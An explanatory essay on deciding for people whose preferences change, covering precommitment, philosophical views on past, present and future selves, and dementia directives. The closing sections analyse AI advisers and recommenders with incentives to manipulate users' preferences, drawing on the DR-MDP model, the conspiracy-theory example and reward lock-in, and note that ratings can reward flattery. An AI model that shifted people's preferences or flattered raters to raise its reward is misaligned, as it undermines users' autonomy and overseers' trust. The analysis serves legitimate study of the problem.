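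Say the worker's department may merge with the sales department, where everyone talks about money. These are the amounts by which a second job would improve her menu:

| News | Adding shorter hours to better pay | Adding better pay to shorter hours |
|---|---|---|
| merger | 2 | 4 |
| no merger | 6 | 2 |

Shorter hours add three times as much without the merger as with it, so the chance that she will want time must be three times as high without it. Better pay adds half as much without the merger, so the chance that she will want pay must be half as high. The only probabilities of wanting time that fit both ratios are 20% with the merger and 60% without it. The right job must then be worth 10 to her if she wants time and 5 if she wants pay.

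This calculation fails if the merger also changes how much each job is worth to her under a given taste. Even if it works, it measures how much weight she now gives each possible future taste, and she could be wrong about that. Sadowski and Krishna's *Dynamic preference for flexibility* (2014) extended the approach to repeated choices and showed that, in its model, an observer can identify from someone's behaviour the process by which they expect their tastes to change.

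### Changes that a planner can foresee

Flexibility is less attractive to someone who knows how her preferences will change and doesn't want to act on the new ones. *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1956) analyses this problem for people who discount later rewards.

Suppose someone discounts by the earlier formula, $R/(1+KD)$, with $K = 0.01$ per day, and can choose between £100 in 365 days and £120 in 395 days. The present values are £21.50 and £24.20, so they plan to wait for the £120. On day 365, the £100 is available at once, while the £120 is still 30 days away and worth £92.30, so they take the £100. Their ranking of the two payments has reversed even though their discounting formula has stayed the same, and they could have predicted this a year earlier.

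Exponential discounting doesn't cause such reversals, because it reduces the value of a reward by the same proportion for every 30 days of delay, whenever those days begin. *"Eyes Open" Self Control* credits Strotz as the first theorist to derive a need for commitment from non-exponential discounting. The economist Alfred Marshall had already described such behaviour, observing that poor people often bought coal or alcohol in small, expensive amounts to avoid keeping a stock at home.

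A worker's choice between a job with better pay and one with shorter hours illustrates the possible responses. In January, she would most like to take the better-paid job for a year and then move to the one with shorter hours, a plan worth 10 by her January preferences. By the same preferences, two years in the better-paid job would be worth 4, and a two-year contract for shorter hours, which she couldn't leave, would be worth 7. She has good reason to expect that by next January she will prefer the better-paid job, whichever job she has.

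A naive planner ignores this. She takes the better-paid job intending to leave, changes her mind, and ends up with the outcome worth 4. A sophisticated planner considers only plans she will carry out, so she rules out the switch and signs the two-year contract, which is worth 7. If she can sign a binding agreement now to change jobs in a year, at a loss of 1, she gets 9. Economists call this kind of agreement precommitment.

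A planner who keeps making long-term plans on the assumption that her preferences will last is planning naively. But foreseeing the change doesn't always alter behaviour. Robert Pollak showed in 1968 that, with logarithmic utility, naive savers save the same amount as sophisticated savers, who foresee the change.

A worker who pays to bind herself prefers a smaller menu, which violates Kreps's first condition. Her choice also goes against the hindsight criterion, because next January she would rather have stayed in the better-paid job than have been forced to leave by the agreement. To choose between keeping her options open and closing them, the adviser therefore has to forecast her preferences and also decide whether her present or later ones should count for more.

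### Planning with a range instead of probabilities

An adviser may be unable to give a probability for each future taste. *Sequential Decision Making under Uncertain Future Preferences* (White, 1984) requires only a range of possible tastes at each stage. The decision maker gives her several objectives non-negative weights that add up to 1. She knows her current weights exactly, and her next weights must be in a set that can depend on her current weights and her past actions.

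White considers three processes that might produce the new weights. A malevolent process always produces the weights that reduce the plan's total value most, and a benevolent one produces those that increase it most. White uses these two mainly to find bounds on the value of a plan, and doesn't claim that either is realistic. The third process is random and, under some further conditions, makes the problem equivalent to a POMDP, the kind of model that Boutilier used to plan questions.

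Suppose the worker's adviser knows only that her $w$ in ten months will be between −1.4 and 0.6. With the earlier payoffs, committing to either job is worth 0 under a malevolent process, so she should keep both jobs open, which is worth 7. Under a benevolent process, either commitment is worth 10, so she should commit. If the range were −0.9 to −0.1, the better-paid job would be worth 10 under both processes, and flexibility would add nothing. Planning for the worst case can therefore lead her to accept 7 instead of a possible 10, even if there is only a tiny chance that her preference will reverse.

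The full manuscript, reprinted in Sage and White (1984), *Development of a Mixed Scanning Interactive System for Decision Support*, has an example about someone who can concentrate on research or teaching each year and will be promoted or dismissed after three years. Early research counts for more because it will have been published by the time of the decision, and recent teaching counts for more because people remember it better. Only the weights at the end matter, so this is a case of the hindsight criterion.

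When the weights could not change, the best strategy generally favoured research early and teaching later. When they could change by up to 0.1 a year in the worst direction, the best strategy put even more emphasis on achieving something in both research and teaching. When the process changing the weights was benevolent, the best strategy was to find out which objective the promotions committee leaned towards and concentrate on it throughout. White suspected that many people would find such an obliging committee unrealistic.

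### Conserving for people with different preferences

Environmental planners face a similar decision when they choose whether to use up something that later generations may value more or less than people do now. Beltratti, Chichilnisky and Heal (1998) ask in *Uncertain Future Preferences and Conservation* whether this uncertainty is a reason to conserve.

Their first model concerns a fixed stock, such as oil, that people value only when they consume it. Consuming an amount $c$ gives utility $u(c)$. At some unknown date this changes permanently, to $(1+\alpha)u(c)$ with probability $q$ (not the drift variance) or to $(1-\beta)u(c)$ with probability $1-q$. The average multiplier is

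$$\Gamma = q(1+\alpha) + (1-q)(1-\beta).$$

If $\Gamma = 1$, the best rate of consumption is the same as if preferences were certain not to change. In a simplified version with two periods, logarithmic utility, no discounting and a stock of 100, the planner should consume $100/(1+\Gamma)$ in the first period. If utility is equally likely to rise or fall by half, $\Gamma$ is 1 and the planner uses 50 now. If the chance of a rise is 70%, $\Gamma$ is 1.2 and the planner uses about 45. So the possibility that later people will value the resource more justifies conserving it only if they will value it more on average.

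Beltratti and colleagues explain that their planner is averse to risk in consumption but neutral towards risk about preferences. Another reason is that the new information is useless to the planner. Multiplying a utility function by 1.5 doesn't change which consumption path is best from then on, so the planner would act the same way after good or bad news. The multiplier matters only because it changes how much later utility counts relative to earlier utility, and this comparison requires a common scale.

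Their second model adds a utility $v(S)$ from the stock $S$ itself, as with a forest that people value while it is standing. The planner then uses up some of the stock and preserves the rest permanently. With a discount rate $\delta$ and constant preferences, depletion stops when

$$\delta u'(0) = v'(S),$$

which means that the last unit is worth as much standing as consumed. If $v$ is logarithmic and the planner would preserve 100 units under the original preferences, the amount becomes 150 if people value the standing forest half as much again, and 50 if they value it half as much.

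When the planner doesn't know which change will occur, depletion stops between these two levels, either above or below 100 depending on the probabilities and sizes of the changes. If an increase is unlikely enough, the planner should preserve less than 100.

Beltratti and colleagues conjecture that this second case favours conservation, because the utility from consuming the resource stays the same if people come to care less about the standing forest. They could not prove this, but a simple example supports it. Suppose felling a hectare is always worth 10, and leaving it standing will turn out to be worth 15 or 5 with equal probability. A planner who waits can leave it standing if that is worth 15, and otherwise fell it and get 10. Waiting is worth (15 + 10)/2 = 12.5, compared with 10 from felling now. The uncertainty is balanced, as in the oil example with $\Gamma = 1$, but here it favours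 conservation because the planner can learn the standing hectare's value before deciding.

### When flexibility costs too much

The worker likewise benefits from waiting only if she can make a better choice later. Let $e_{\text{now}}$ be the chance that committing today puts her in the job she won't want, $e_{\text{later}}$ the chance that she still ends up in the wrong job after waiting, $L$ the loss from being in the wrong job, and $C$ the cost of keeping both open. Flexibility is worth buying when

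$$(e_{\text{now}} - e_{\text{later}})\,L > C.$$

The earlier calculation assumed that in ten months she would know what she wanted, so $e_{\text{later}}$ was zero and the left side was 0.32 × 10 = 3.2, just above the cost of 3. If her adviser had to choose for her then, using only one more rating as noisy as January's, the choice would be right about 84% of the time. Keeping both jobs open would then be worth 8.4 − 3 = 5.4, so she should commit now.

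Flexibility is also worth less when any reversal is likely to be slight. The $L$ in the formula does not account for this, but the adviser can measure gains and losses by $w$ itself if an extra pound matters equally to her whatever her taste for free time. The forecast with mean −0.4 and variance 0.71 gives an average difference of 0.75 between the two jobs in ten months' time. If the 10 points stand for this difference, keeping both open costs the equivalent of about £900 a year in pay. Being able to choose later is worth only about £690 a year, because if she comes to prefer the shorter hours, she will probably prefer them by less than the average difference. On this scale, she should therefore take the better-paid job now.

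She may also have enough flexibility already. If she could switch from the better-paid job to the other one after ten months with a loss of 2, committing to the better-paid job would be worth 0.68 × 10 + 0.32 × 8, or about 9.4, and she would have no reason to give up 3 for temporary work.

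## Whether past, present or future preferences should count

Most of the calculations so far judged a job by whether the worker will want it later. That is a decision about which of her preferences to serve, and a better forecast would not settle it. Suppose the adviser knows exactly how her taste will change, and that it will change in this way whichever job she takes. On a common scale, her utilities are:

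| When | Shorter hours | Better pay |
|---|---|---|
| last March | 8 | 5 |
| this January, when she must choose | 4 | 6 |
| five years from now | 6 | 5 |

The adviser still can't recommend a job without deciding how much each row matters:

| Preferences that count | Shorter hours | Better pay | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| January's only | 4 | 6 | better pay |
| all three equally | 6 | 5.3 | shorter hours |
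| January's and the later ones equally | 5 | 5.5 | better pay |
| the later ones only | 6 | 5 | shorter hours |

Witsenhausen's hindsight criterion corresponds to the last rule, while Strotz's planners who bind themselves follow the first.

### Serving present preferences

The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed the first rule in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), where he called it the present-aim theory. Under its simplest version, a person has most reason to do whatever best achieves her present aims, so her future matters only if she cares about it now.

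Parfit directs his argument for the theory at people who think everyone should pursue their own interests over their whole life. A self-interested worker may ask why she should make sacrifices for other people's aims. Parfit points out that she can equally ask why she should make sacrifices now for aims she won't have for another five years. If her reasons can depend on who she is, it is hard to see why they can't also depend on when she is acting.

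One objection is that the theory permits recklessness. A worker who cares nothing about her old age would have no reason to save for it, even if she knew she would be poor and regret not saving. Parfit also describes a stricter version, in which rationality can require some aims, such as concern for one's future. This version answers the objection, but an adviser who accepts it can no longer rely only on the worker's current preferences.

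Some apparent conflicts between present and future don't involve a change in fundamental preferences. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes Erik, who can pay £50 now for a trip to a theme park when he is ninety. He would love the trip today but probably won't at ninety. If he wants to enjoy his old age, his present preferences already give him a reason not to pay. Fernando's case is harder. His pension scheme lets him irrevocably commit 10% of his pension to effective charities. He wants to do this now, but he knows that when he retires he will want his children to have the money.

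Parfit's example of a Russian nobleman adds a second person. The nobleman, a young socialist, expects to inherit large estates and wants to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse even if he later asks her to agree, which he does in middle age.

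The present-aim theory implies that the young man was right to bind himself and that the older man is right to ask for his release. But it doesn't settle whose wishes his wife should follow. An adviser faces the same problem whenever someone's earlier instructions conflict with their later wishes.

### Counting all times equally

Thomas Nagel argued in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) that reasons for acting don't depend on the date. Someone who will need to speak Italian in six weeks has a reason to start learning it now, even if they have no present desire to speak it. Nagel thought that a person who denies this fails to see the present as just one of many equally real times in their life. According to many theories of prudence, too, the mere date of a benefit should not affect its importance.

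The Italian example is persuasive partly because the learner has nothing against speaking Italian, whereas Fernando objects to what he will later want. Nagel himself was unsure whether values that a person now finds pernicious would give them reasons just because they will hold those values later.

Equal treatment also requires deciding what to count, such as tastes or years. The third rule in the table gives January's taste and the later one equal weight, and it favours the better pay. But if January's taste lasts one year and the later one lasts four, counting each year equally puts the shorter hours ahead by (1 × (−2) + 4 × 1)/5 = 0.4.

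A further problem arises when the choice affects which preferences the person will have. Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, considers someone who will prefer being unmarried if they marry, and being married if they don't. He argues that a person's feelings about a life they don't lead are irrelevant to what is prudent. Suppose this person would rate marriage at 4 and single life at 6 if married, but marriage at 9 and single life at 5 if single. Bykvist's principle excludes the 6 and the 9, which rate the life the person isn't leading, and leaves 4 for marrying and 5 for staying single.

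### When past preferences still matter

Someone who treats all times equally must also count past preferences. Parfit recalled that when he was young, he wanted more than anything to be a poet, and to be one even if he later stopped wanting it. He asked whether this desire gave him any reason to write poems after he had lost it. Most people would probably say no, but someone who treats all times equally can't dismiss the desire just because it is past.

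Many past preferences lapse for a simpler reason, which is that they depended on the person still having them later. In March, the worker presumably wanted shorter hours on the assumption that she would still like them when she started the job. The nobleman's wish was about a later time, and he meant it to apply even if he changed his mind. The philosopher R. M. Hare called a present preference about a later time a "now-for-then" preference. If any past preferences can bind a person, the strongest case is for those formed in anticipation of a change of mind.

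Richard Brandt thought it would be strange for people to base their own choices partly on what they wanted ten years ago. Parfit and James Griffin offered a counterexample, in which a lifelong atheist becomes frightened on his deathbed and wants a priest. Pettigrew suggests that this man may still hold his old values but be too terrified to act on them. His present values would then be enough to explain why he shouldn't call the priest. Pettigrew contrasts him with an atheist who converts after seeing Michelangelo's *Pietà*, while expecting to live for many years, and is then fatally injured in a car accident. It seems fine for her to call a priest, because her values really have changed.

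Pettigrew thinks past preferences do sometimes count, but for a different reason. Blandine spent years preparing to be a musician, and studied hard at school so that she could support herself. Two weeks ago, she lost interest in music and decided she wanted to study physics. Her earlier work earned her the university place she now wants. Pettigrew compares her to a student whose grandmother made sacrifices for her education and hoped she would go to university. He argues that people who have justly benefited from certain sacrifices are obliged to give some weight to the preferences of whoever made those sacrifices, including their own past selves.

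One objection to the comparison is that Blandine abandoned her wish, while the grandmother never did. Pettigrew replies that Blandine is best seen as a group of selves, each of which kept its values for as long as it existed. The argument therefore depends on this view of persons. Even if it succeeds, it gives little reason to count the worker's March preference, since she gave up nothing for it.

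### A separate agent at each moment

Brian Hedden defended a more radical view in *Time-Slice Rationality* (2015). He argued that rationality places requirements on a person only at a single time, and that her beliefs about her own past or future attitudes play the same role as her beliefs about other people's. One of his arguments uses puzzles about personal identity. If a machine destroyed the worker and made two exact copies of her, philosophers could argue about whether either copy was her, but the copies wouldn't need to settle that question to know what it was rational to believe or do.

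If Hedden is right, the worker has no special rational duty to carry out her March plans or prepare for her later tastes. She may still care about her later self, as she might about a friend.

Critics object that this permits her to defeat her own purposes. Suppose she pays £100 every January to switch to a better-paid contract and £100 every June to switch back. Each switch suits her at the time, but each year she ends up with the contract she started with and £200 less. Hedden accepts that every choice in such a series can be rational, just as several people can each act rationally and produce a result that is bad for all of them. The adviser can agree and still look for a contract that spares her the fees.

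### Combining the selves

Pettigrew doesn't choose one self to serve. He treats the worker's past, present and future selves as members of a group and combines their utilities. Let a state $s$ specify both what happens in the world, $w^s$, and how her utilities change over time. The value of an act $a$ is then

$$V(a) = \sum_s P^a(s)\sum_i \alpha_{s,i}\,U^a_{s,i}(w^s).$$

Here $P^a(s)$ is the probability she now gives to state $s$ if she does $a$. $U^a_{s,i}(w^s)$ is the utility that her self at time $i$ assigns to the result, and $\alpha_{s,i}$ is that self's weight. The weights in each state are at least zero and add up to 1, so all four rules in the table are special cases.

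The formula uses only present probabilities because, if she is rational, her current beliefs already take account of what she can learn from her past and future beliefs. The same argument doesn't apply to utilities, because although all her selves want accurate beliefs, a self whose values she ignored would have grounds for complaint.

Pettigrew's main example is Aneri, who is choosing between the police and a conservation job. At present, the police job has a utility of 3 for her and the conservation job 5. If she joins the police, she will come to value conformity more, and her utilities will become 10 for the police job and 1 for the conservation job. If she takes the conservation job, her values won't change. Suppose her past selves have no weight, her present self has weight $\alpha$ and her future self has weight $1-\alpha$. The police job is then worth $3\alpha + 10(1-\alpha)$ and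 the conservation job is worth 5, so she should join the police if $\alpha$ is below 5/7. The calculation leaves out the utility of 1, because she would assign it to the conservation job only if she had joined the police instead. In this respect, the method agrees with Bykvist's principle.

Pettigrew argues for averaging on the grounds that a compromise should be no further than necessary from anyone's utilities. The worker's three selves have utilities of (8, 5), (4, 6) and (6, 5), with the shorter hours listed first and the better pay second. A compromise of (6, 3) would be 2.8, 3.6 and 2.0 away from these. The equal-weight average, (6, 5.3), is closer to all three, at distances of 2.0, 2.1 and 0.3.

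In general, for any proposal that is not a weighted average, some alternative is closer to every self, and no weighted average can be improved on in this way. The result depends on measuring distance as one would on a map. Pettigrew derives this measure from five conditions, which a critic could dispute. The result doesn't favour any particular weights, since using January's utilities alone is also a weighted average, with all the weight on January.

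### Comparing the selves

Here the common scale must fix the zero points as well as the units, because Aneri's police-officer self exists only if she joins the police. Adding 6 to all of that self's utilities would make joining look better without changing the value of the conservation job.

Pettigrew rejects the 0-to-1 scale described earlier because, on it, a man could raise his utility for a lemon ice cream by imagining ever more horrible tortures. He proposes matching intervals of utility across times instead. Suppose one outcome has a utility of 7 for Aneri now and another has 5. If she judges that the second outcome's utility will fall by as much as the present gap, its later utility is 3. This judgement and another suitable one about different outcomes together fix the zero and unit of her later utility scale.

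These comparisons are easier to make after the change than before it, when Aneri has to choose. They also require her to foresee what her new values will be like, and L. A. Paul's work on transformative experience gives reason to doubt that she can.

Pettigrew also admits that his method can give different answers depending on how finely the outcomes are described. In his example, someone is deciding whether to adopt a child called Sophie. Every self gives adopting a utility of 2 and not adopting a utility of 1, so adoption wins. A finer description splits adoption into two outcomes, one where Sophie turns out to be an introvert and one where she turns out to be an extrovert. The parent's later utilities for these outcomes depend on the evidence so far about Sophie's personality. Each self's expected utility for adoption is still 2, but if the selves are weighted equally, the combined value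 falls to 0 and adoption loses.

The reversal happens because the later selves' utilities change along with their beliefs, while the formula combines those utilities with present probabilities. Pettigrew's solution is to include every detail that any of the selves will ever care about, but an adviser can rarely list them all.

### Setting the weights

Pettigrew finds almost no rational limits on the weights beyond the requirement that they add up to 1. He denies that rationality requires equal weights, because equal weights can alienate people from their own decisions. He suggests giving more weight to selves with stronger connections to the present one, such as shared memories, beliefs and values, or sacrifices they made that benefited it.

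The worker's adviser would have difficulty applying this, because nobody can measure psychological connections precisely enough to settle the weights. With weights of 0.2 for March, 0.5 for January and 0.3 for the later self, the better pay scores 0.1 higher than the shorter hours. If the adviser moves 0.05 from January to March, the shorter hours score 0.15 higher.

Burri (2022), in her *Review of Richard Pettigrew’s Choosing for Changing Selves*, makes a broader objection. In the published book, Fernando's later self wants to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets, and Pettigrew thinks Fernando should bind himself to give it to charity. Burri imagines Fernanda, who wants portraits now but will prefer charity when she retires. If the present self deserves more weight because of its closer connections, Fernanda should commit the money to portraits. Burri thinks it is at least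 reasonable to give her later values more weight because they are morally better.

The theory can allow this, since it lets people choose weights for moral reasons too. Burri objects that it therefore offers little practical guidance, although she doubts that any decision theory can do much better. The formula still shows what a recommendation depends on. If March gets no weight, the formula recommends the shorter hours only if the worker's later self gets more than two thirds of the weight. The adviser can ask her whether she cares that much about what she will want in five years.

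### Advance directives in dementia

Doctors face this problem when they treat a patient with dementia who signed instructions about medical care years earlier. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discusses Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seems to enjoy her days. Suppose that, while she was still competent, she signed a document refusing treatment for any life-threatening illness if she developed dementia. She now has pneumonia, and antibiotics would probably cure it.

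Dworkin thinks her doctors should follow the document. He distinguishes experiential interests, such as enjoying a meal or a painting class, from critical interests, which concern what makes a life good as a whole. In his view, autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives according to their own convictions. Margo can no longer do this, so her earlier decision still has authority. He also thinks following it is good for her, because her critical interests survive even though she has forgotten them.

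Rebecca Dresser replied in 1995 that many people don't plan their lives around convictions of this kind. They may also sign directives without knowing much about dementia, expecting a misery that never comes. A competent patient who had been wrong about an illness could reconsider, but Margo can't. Dresser gives priority to the present patient, who enjoys her life and would lose it if doctors followed the directive.

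Counting only Margo's present preferences supports treatment, because she has to be alive to keep doing what she enjoys. Counting only her final preferences also supports it. For Hedden, the directive Margo signed is much like another person's wish about her, and one person can't normally refuse life-saving treatment for someone else who is enjoying life. Counting her preferences at all times equally could favour the directive if she held the convictions behind it for decades, but that depends on whether a conviction gains weight with each year she held it.

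Pettigrew's suggestion about connections doesn't resolve the dispute. The connections between the woman who signed the directive and Margo as she is now are weak. From the signer's point of view, this means the directive should be followed, but from Margo's present point of view it counts against the directive. Pettigrew meant his theory for a person making her own decision, whereas the doctors have to choose which self's point of view to take.

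The answer also depends on the patient and the treatment. Agnieszka Jaworska argued in 1999 that many people with dementia can still value things, not merely want them, after they lose their sense of their life as a whole. Dworkin's case is weaker for these patients. Dresser's point about ignorance is weaker if the person who signed the directive had spent years caring for a parent with dementia. The directive is easier to defend when it refuses a painful operation than when it refuses a few days of antibiotics for a contented patient.

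### Asking others to refuse later wishes

Margo's document doesn't cover what to do if she later asks for treatment. In a self-binding request, a person explicitly asks others to override her later wishes. For example, some people with bipolar disorder ask their doctors, while they are well, to treat them during a future manic episode even if they object at the time. These are often called Ulysses contracts, after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas to be released.

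The case for honouring these requests is strongest when the change is brief and the person's earlier values return. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, observes that changes in values can be short-lived or lasting, and can come from outside or from within. Someone who recovers from mania can say whether the doctors were right to override the refusal, and can withdraw the request before the next episode. The person may therefore support the request both before and after an episode, and oppose it only during the episode.

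Later approval is not always a good justification, though. Pettigrew describes Deborah, who has a virus that would give any child she conceived now a very high risk of aggressive cancer at around forty. The risk will disappear if she waits three months. If she doesn't wait, she will probably love that particular child so much that she will be glad she didn't, but that is a poor reason not to wait. In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2022) discusses a similar worry that people may later approve of how a government steered their choices only because their values have changed.

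The nobleman's request is harder to justify than the patient's, because his new values may last for the rest of his life. Parfit thought that the nobleman's wife might regard the young man who received her promise as a different self, in which case the older man couldn't release her from it. But if the two selves are that distinct, the young man's right to give away the older man's property is also less clear. She has a better reason to refuse the older man if she thinks the peasants have a just claim to the land, but that reason doesn't depend on the promise.

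Suppose the worker had asked her adviser in March to ignore any later request for the better-paid job. If she feared that she would panic over a bill, the adviser could agree to wait a month before acting on such a request, provided the employers kept their offers open. The delay would keep her from acting on a passing mood. If she still wanted the job after that month and could explain why, the adviser should normally help her take it.

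## When the decision system itself changes the preferences

So far, the worker's taste has changed for reasons unrelated to her adviser. Now suppose an automated adviser sends her articles every month and will recommend a job in ten months. Its designers score it by how strongly she then prefers the recommended job to the other one. Her taste weight today is 0.2, so she slightly favours the shorter hours. Leaving random drift aside, an adviser that doesn't affect her taste will score 0.2. If it sends articles about salaries that lower $w$ by 0.3 a month, $w$ falls to −2.8. It then recommends the better-paid job, which she currently likes less, and scores 2.8.

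The random-walk model needs only one more term to represent this:

$$w_t = w_{t-1} + b\,a_t + \eta_t.$$

Here $a_t$ is 1 in months when the adviser sends an article and 0 otherwise, and $b$ is −0.3. Unless $b$ is zero, the adviser can change her taste as well as forecast it, and it has an incentive to do so if it is rewarded for her later satisfaction. A system that learns by trial and error doesn't need the equation, because it only has to discover that salary articles lead to higher scores.

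An adviser that changes a person's preferences to raise its own score undermines the hindsight criterion. Witsenhausen judged decisions by the person's final preferences because he assumed that people learn from experience, but that assumption gives no reason to defer to preferences the adviser produced in this way.

### A decision process with changing rewards

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, developed a general model of this problem. It extends the Markov decision process, a standard model in which a system acts step by step and collects a reward at each step. Their version, the dynamic reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP), has five elements:

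$$\langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle.$$

$S$ is the set of possible states of the world, $A$ is the set of actions open to the system, and $\Theta$ is the set of cognitive states the person might be in. The reward function $R_\theta(s, a, s')$ gives how highly someone in cognitive state $\theta$ rates the system taking action $a$ in state $s$ when state $s'$ follows. The transition function $T(s', \theta' \mid s, \theta, a)$ gives the probability that the world moves to state $s'$ and the person to cognitive state $\theta'$. Because this probability depends on $a$, the system's action can change the person's cognitive state.

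A person in one cognitive state can also rate actions that the system would take when they are in another. The young Russian nobleman, for instance, had firm views about what should happen after his ideals faded.

A cognitive state includes anything that affects the person's ratings, such as beliefs and moods, so a change in $\theta$ is not always drift. Carroll and colleagues leave it to the modeller to separate drift from other changes, and doubt that current reward-learning methods can do this reliably.

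They define influence by comparison with a policy of doing nothing, $\pi_{\text{noop}}$. Let $\xi^\theta$ be the sequence of cognitive states a person goes through. A policy $\pi$ influences the person if

$$P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) \neq P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}}).$$

An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy for it influences the person. This definition includes side effects, so the system does not have to intend the change or even represent it.

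If some policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have, the system can follow it. A problem with no such policy is normatively ambiguous, meaning that someone has to decide which of those reward functions should count.

Carroll and colleagues argue that treating $\theta$ as part of the state of the world, with one reward function that depends on it, either assumes that the person's ratings at each moment should determine the objective or leaves the objective unspecified. An ordinary decision process can represent an objective, but someone has to choose it first.

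### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Their main example is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist at the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. In his natural state, he rates doing nothing at +10 and being shown conspiracies at −100. As a conspiracy theorist, he rates doing nothing at −100 and being shown conspiracies at +100. Each version of Bob wants the system to always follow his own ratings, even when he is the other version, so it is normatively ambiguous which ratings the system should follow.

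Suppose the system adds up Bob's ratings, taking each one from Bob as he is at that step. The first conspiracy theory costs 100, because natural Bob rates it, and each later one earns 100. Over $H$ steps, the totals are $-100 + 100(H-1)$ for always showing them and $10H$ for doing nothing:

| Steps | Always show conspiracies | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
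| 10 | 800 | 100 |

From three steps on, the best policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, although he starts out strongly opposed to it.

This result depends on rating outcomes for natural Bob and the conspiracy theorist on a common scale. Multiplying all of natural Bob's ratings by 10 leaves his preferences unchanged, but doing nothing then earns 100 a step, and the total from influencing him never catches up. The system can't set the scale by asking Bob how much is at stake, because natural Bob could exaggerate his objection to protect himself. The conspiracy theorist could do the same, and neither would have a natural point at which to stop.

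Even with an agreed scale, the ratings would not determine whether influencing someone's preferences is acceptable. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone on the couch. Her AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want now but will want once she has energy. Her ratings and transitions are the same as Bob's. Many people would approve of the nudge but disapprove of the conspiracy theories, so no rule that uses only the ratings and transitions can match both judgments.

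### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives that a designer might choose. The third column of the table gives the best policy for Bob if he starts in his natural state.

| Objective | What the system maximises | Result for Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| real-time reward | each step, as rated by the person at that step | influence, from three steps on | pays for making people easier to satisfy |
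| final reward | all steps, as rated by the person at the end | influence, even with one step | ignores every earlier objection |
| initial reward | all steps, as rated by the person at the start | do nothing | can lock in old preferences, and can still cause influence |
| natural-shifts reward | each step, as rated by the person they would have become without the system | do nothing | takes the natural course as the standard, and can still cause influence |
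| constrained real-time reward | real-time reward, using only policies without influence | do nothing | also forbids good influence |
| myopic reward | the next step only, as rated by the person now | do nothing | can favour influence with quick rewards |
| privileged reward | all steps, as rated by one chosen reward function | depends on the choice | somebody must justify the choice |
| Pareto rule | a policy that no reachable reward function ranks below inaction | do nothing | may permit only inaction |

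Existing systems, when simplified, resemble several rows. A recommender system trained on clicks over a long period roughly maximises real-time reward, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Training a language model on people's ratings of finished responses resembles maximising final reward, so a response can earn a high rating by flattering the rater or hiding information.

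Initial reward can still lead a system to manipulate preferences, although it looks safest because a system judged only by the starting preferences seems to gain nothing by changing them. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his ratings, the best policy under initial reward is to keep showing him conspiracies, and to convert him again if he returns to his natural state. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob for new ratings every month might not help, since the converted Bob would ask for more of the same.

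A system can also lock in a preference by keeping people away from experiences that would change it. Carroll and colleagues describe a cooking game in which a player at first enjoys only delivering finished dishes, but comes to enjoy whatever task they do. After putting a single onion in a pot, the player would care equally about both tasks. A robot partner that serves the initial preference would therefore block the player from putting any onions in pots, even when the player's adding onions would help them both. An adviser fixed on the worker's March answer would likewise have a reason to keep her from trying a four-day week.

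A system that serves a person's initial preferences can also change them. Carroll and colleagues adapt Parfit's recollection of wanting to be a poet into a case where Derek has this ambition but will come to dislike the life. His assistant can push him into it. Judged by his initial ratings, the assistant should keep pushing him, even though he then becomes someone who rates each step at −10. The change in his preferences is a side effect of getting him what he wanted, not part of the system's objective, and his later dissatisfaction doesn't count because the system is judged only by his initial ratings.

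Natural-shifts reward fails in the same case, because without the assistant Derek would still want to be a poet. The same argument applies to a privileged reward function that favours poetry. The constrained objective does protect Derek, since it forbids any policy that would change his attitude. But it would also forbid a therapist or teacher from changing anyone's preferences for the better.

The Pareto rule tries to allow good influence without saying in general what makes it good. It requires

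$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every reachable } \theta,$$

where $EU_\theta$ is the expected total reward as rated by $\theta$. Among the policies that pass, the system must pick one that it can't improve for one reward function without making it worse for another. If the adviser can negotiate two fewer hours a week at the worker's present job with no loss of pay, she should approve whether she cares more about time or money. The rule therefore permits it.

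The rule has the advantage of not needing a common scale, because it compares each reward function only with itself. Its drawback is that a single reward function can rule out a policy. Natural Bob prefers inaction to every policy that might show him a conspiracy theory, so the rule leaves only inaction. Diana likewise gets no nudge, even if everyone who knows her thinks she needs one. In the worker's choice between the two jobs, a taste for time will usually rule out the job that a taste for money favours, and vice versa. Adding more reachable reward functions can only shrink the set of permitted policies.

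### Long and short horizons

A system's horizon is the number of future steps whose rewards it counts. Carroll and colleagues proved that, under real-time reward, a long enough horizon makes influence optimal in a broad class of cases. Their theorem covers a finite problem without randomness, in which the person has two possible reward functions and a particular action changes the first into the second for good. Let $\bar r_{\text{after}}$ be the long-run average reward per step that some policy can earn after the change, and $\bar r_{\text{without}}$ the highest average available without ever causing it. If

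$$\bar r_{\text{after}} - \bar r_{\text{without}} > \varepsilon$$

for some positive $\varepsilon$, there is an incentive for influence once the horizon is long enough. The reason is that bringing about the change costs a fixed amount, whereas the gain recurs at every step afterwards.

Suppose the worker's adviser receives a reward of 2 a month for serving her present taste. A six-month campaign to change her taste brings no reward while it lasts, but 2.5 a month afterwards. Over $H$ months, the campaign brings a total of $2.5(H-6)$, which exceeds $2H$ when $H$ is above 30. If the later reward were only 2.1 a month, $H$ would have to be above 126. The theorem therefore covers even people who are only slightly easier to please after the change, although few real systems plan so far ahead.

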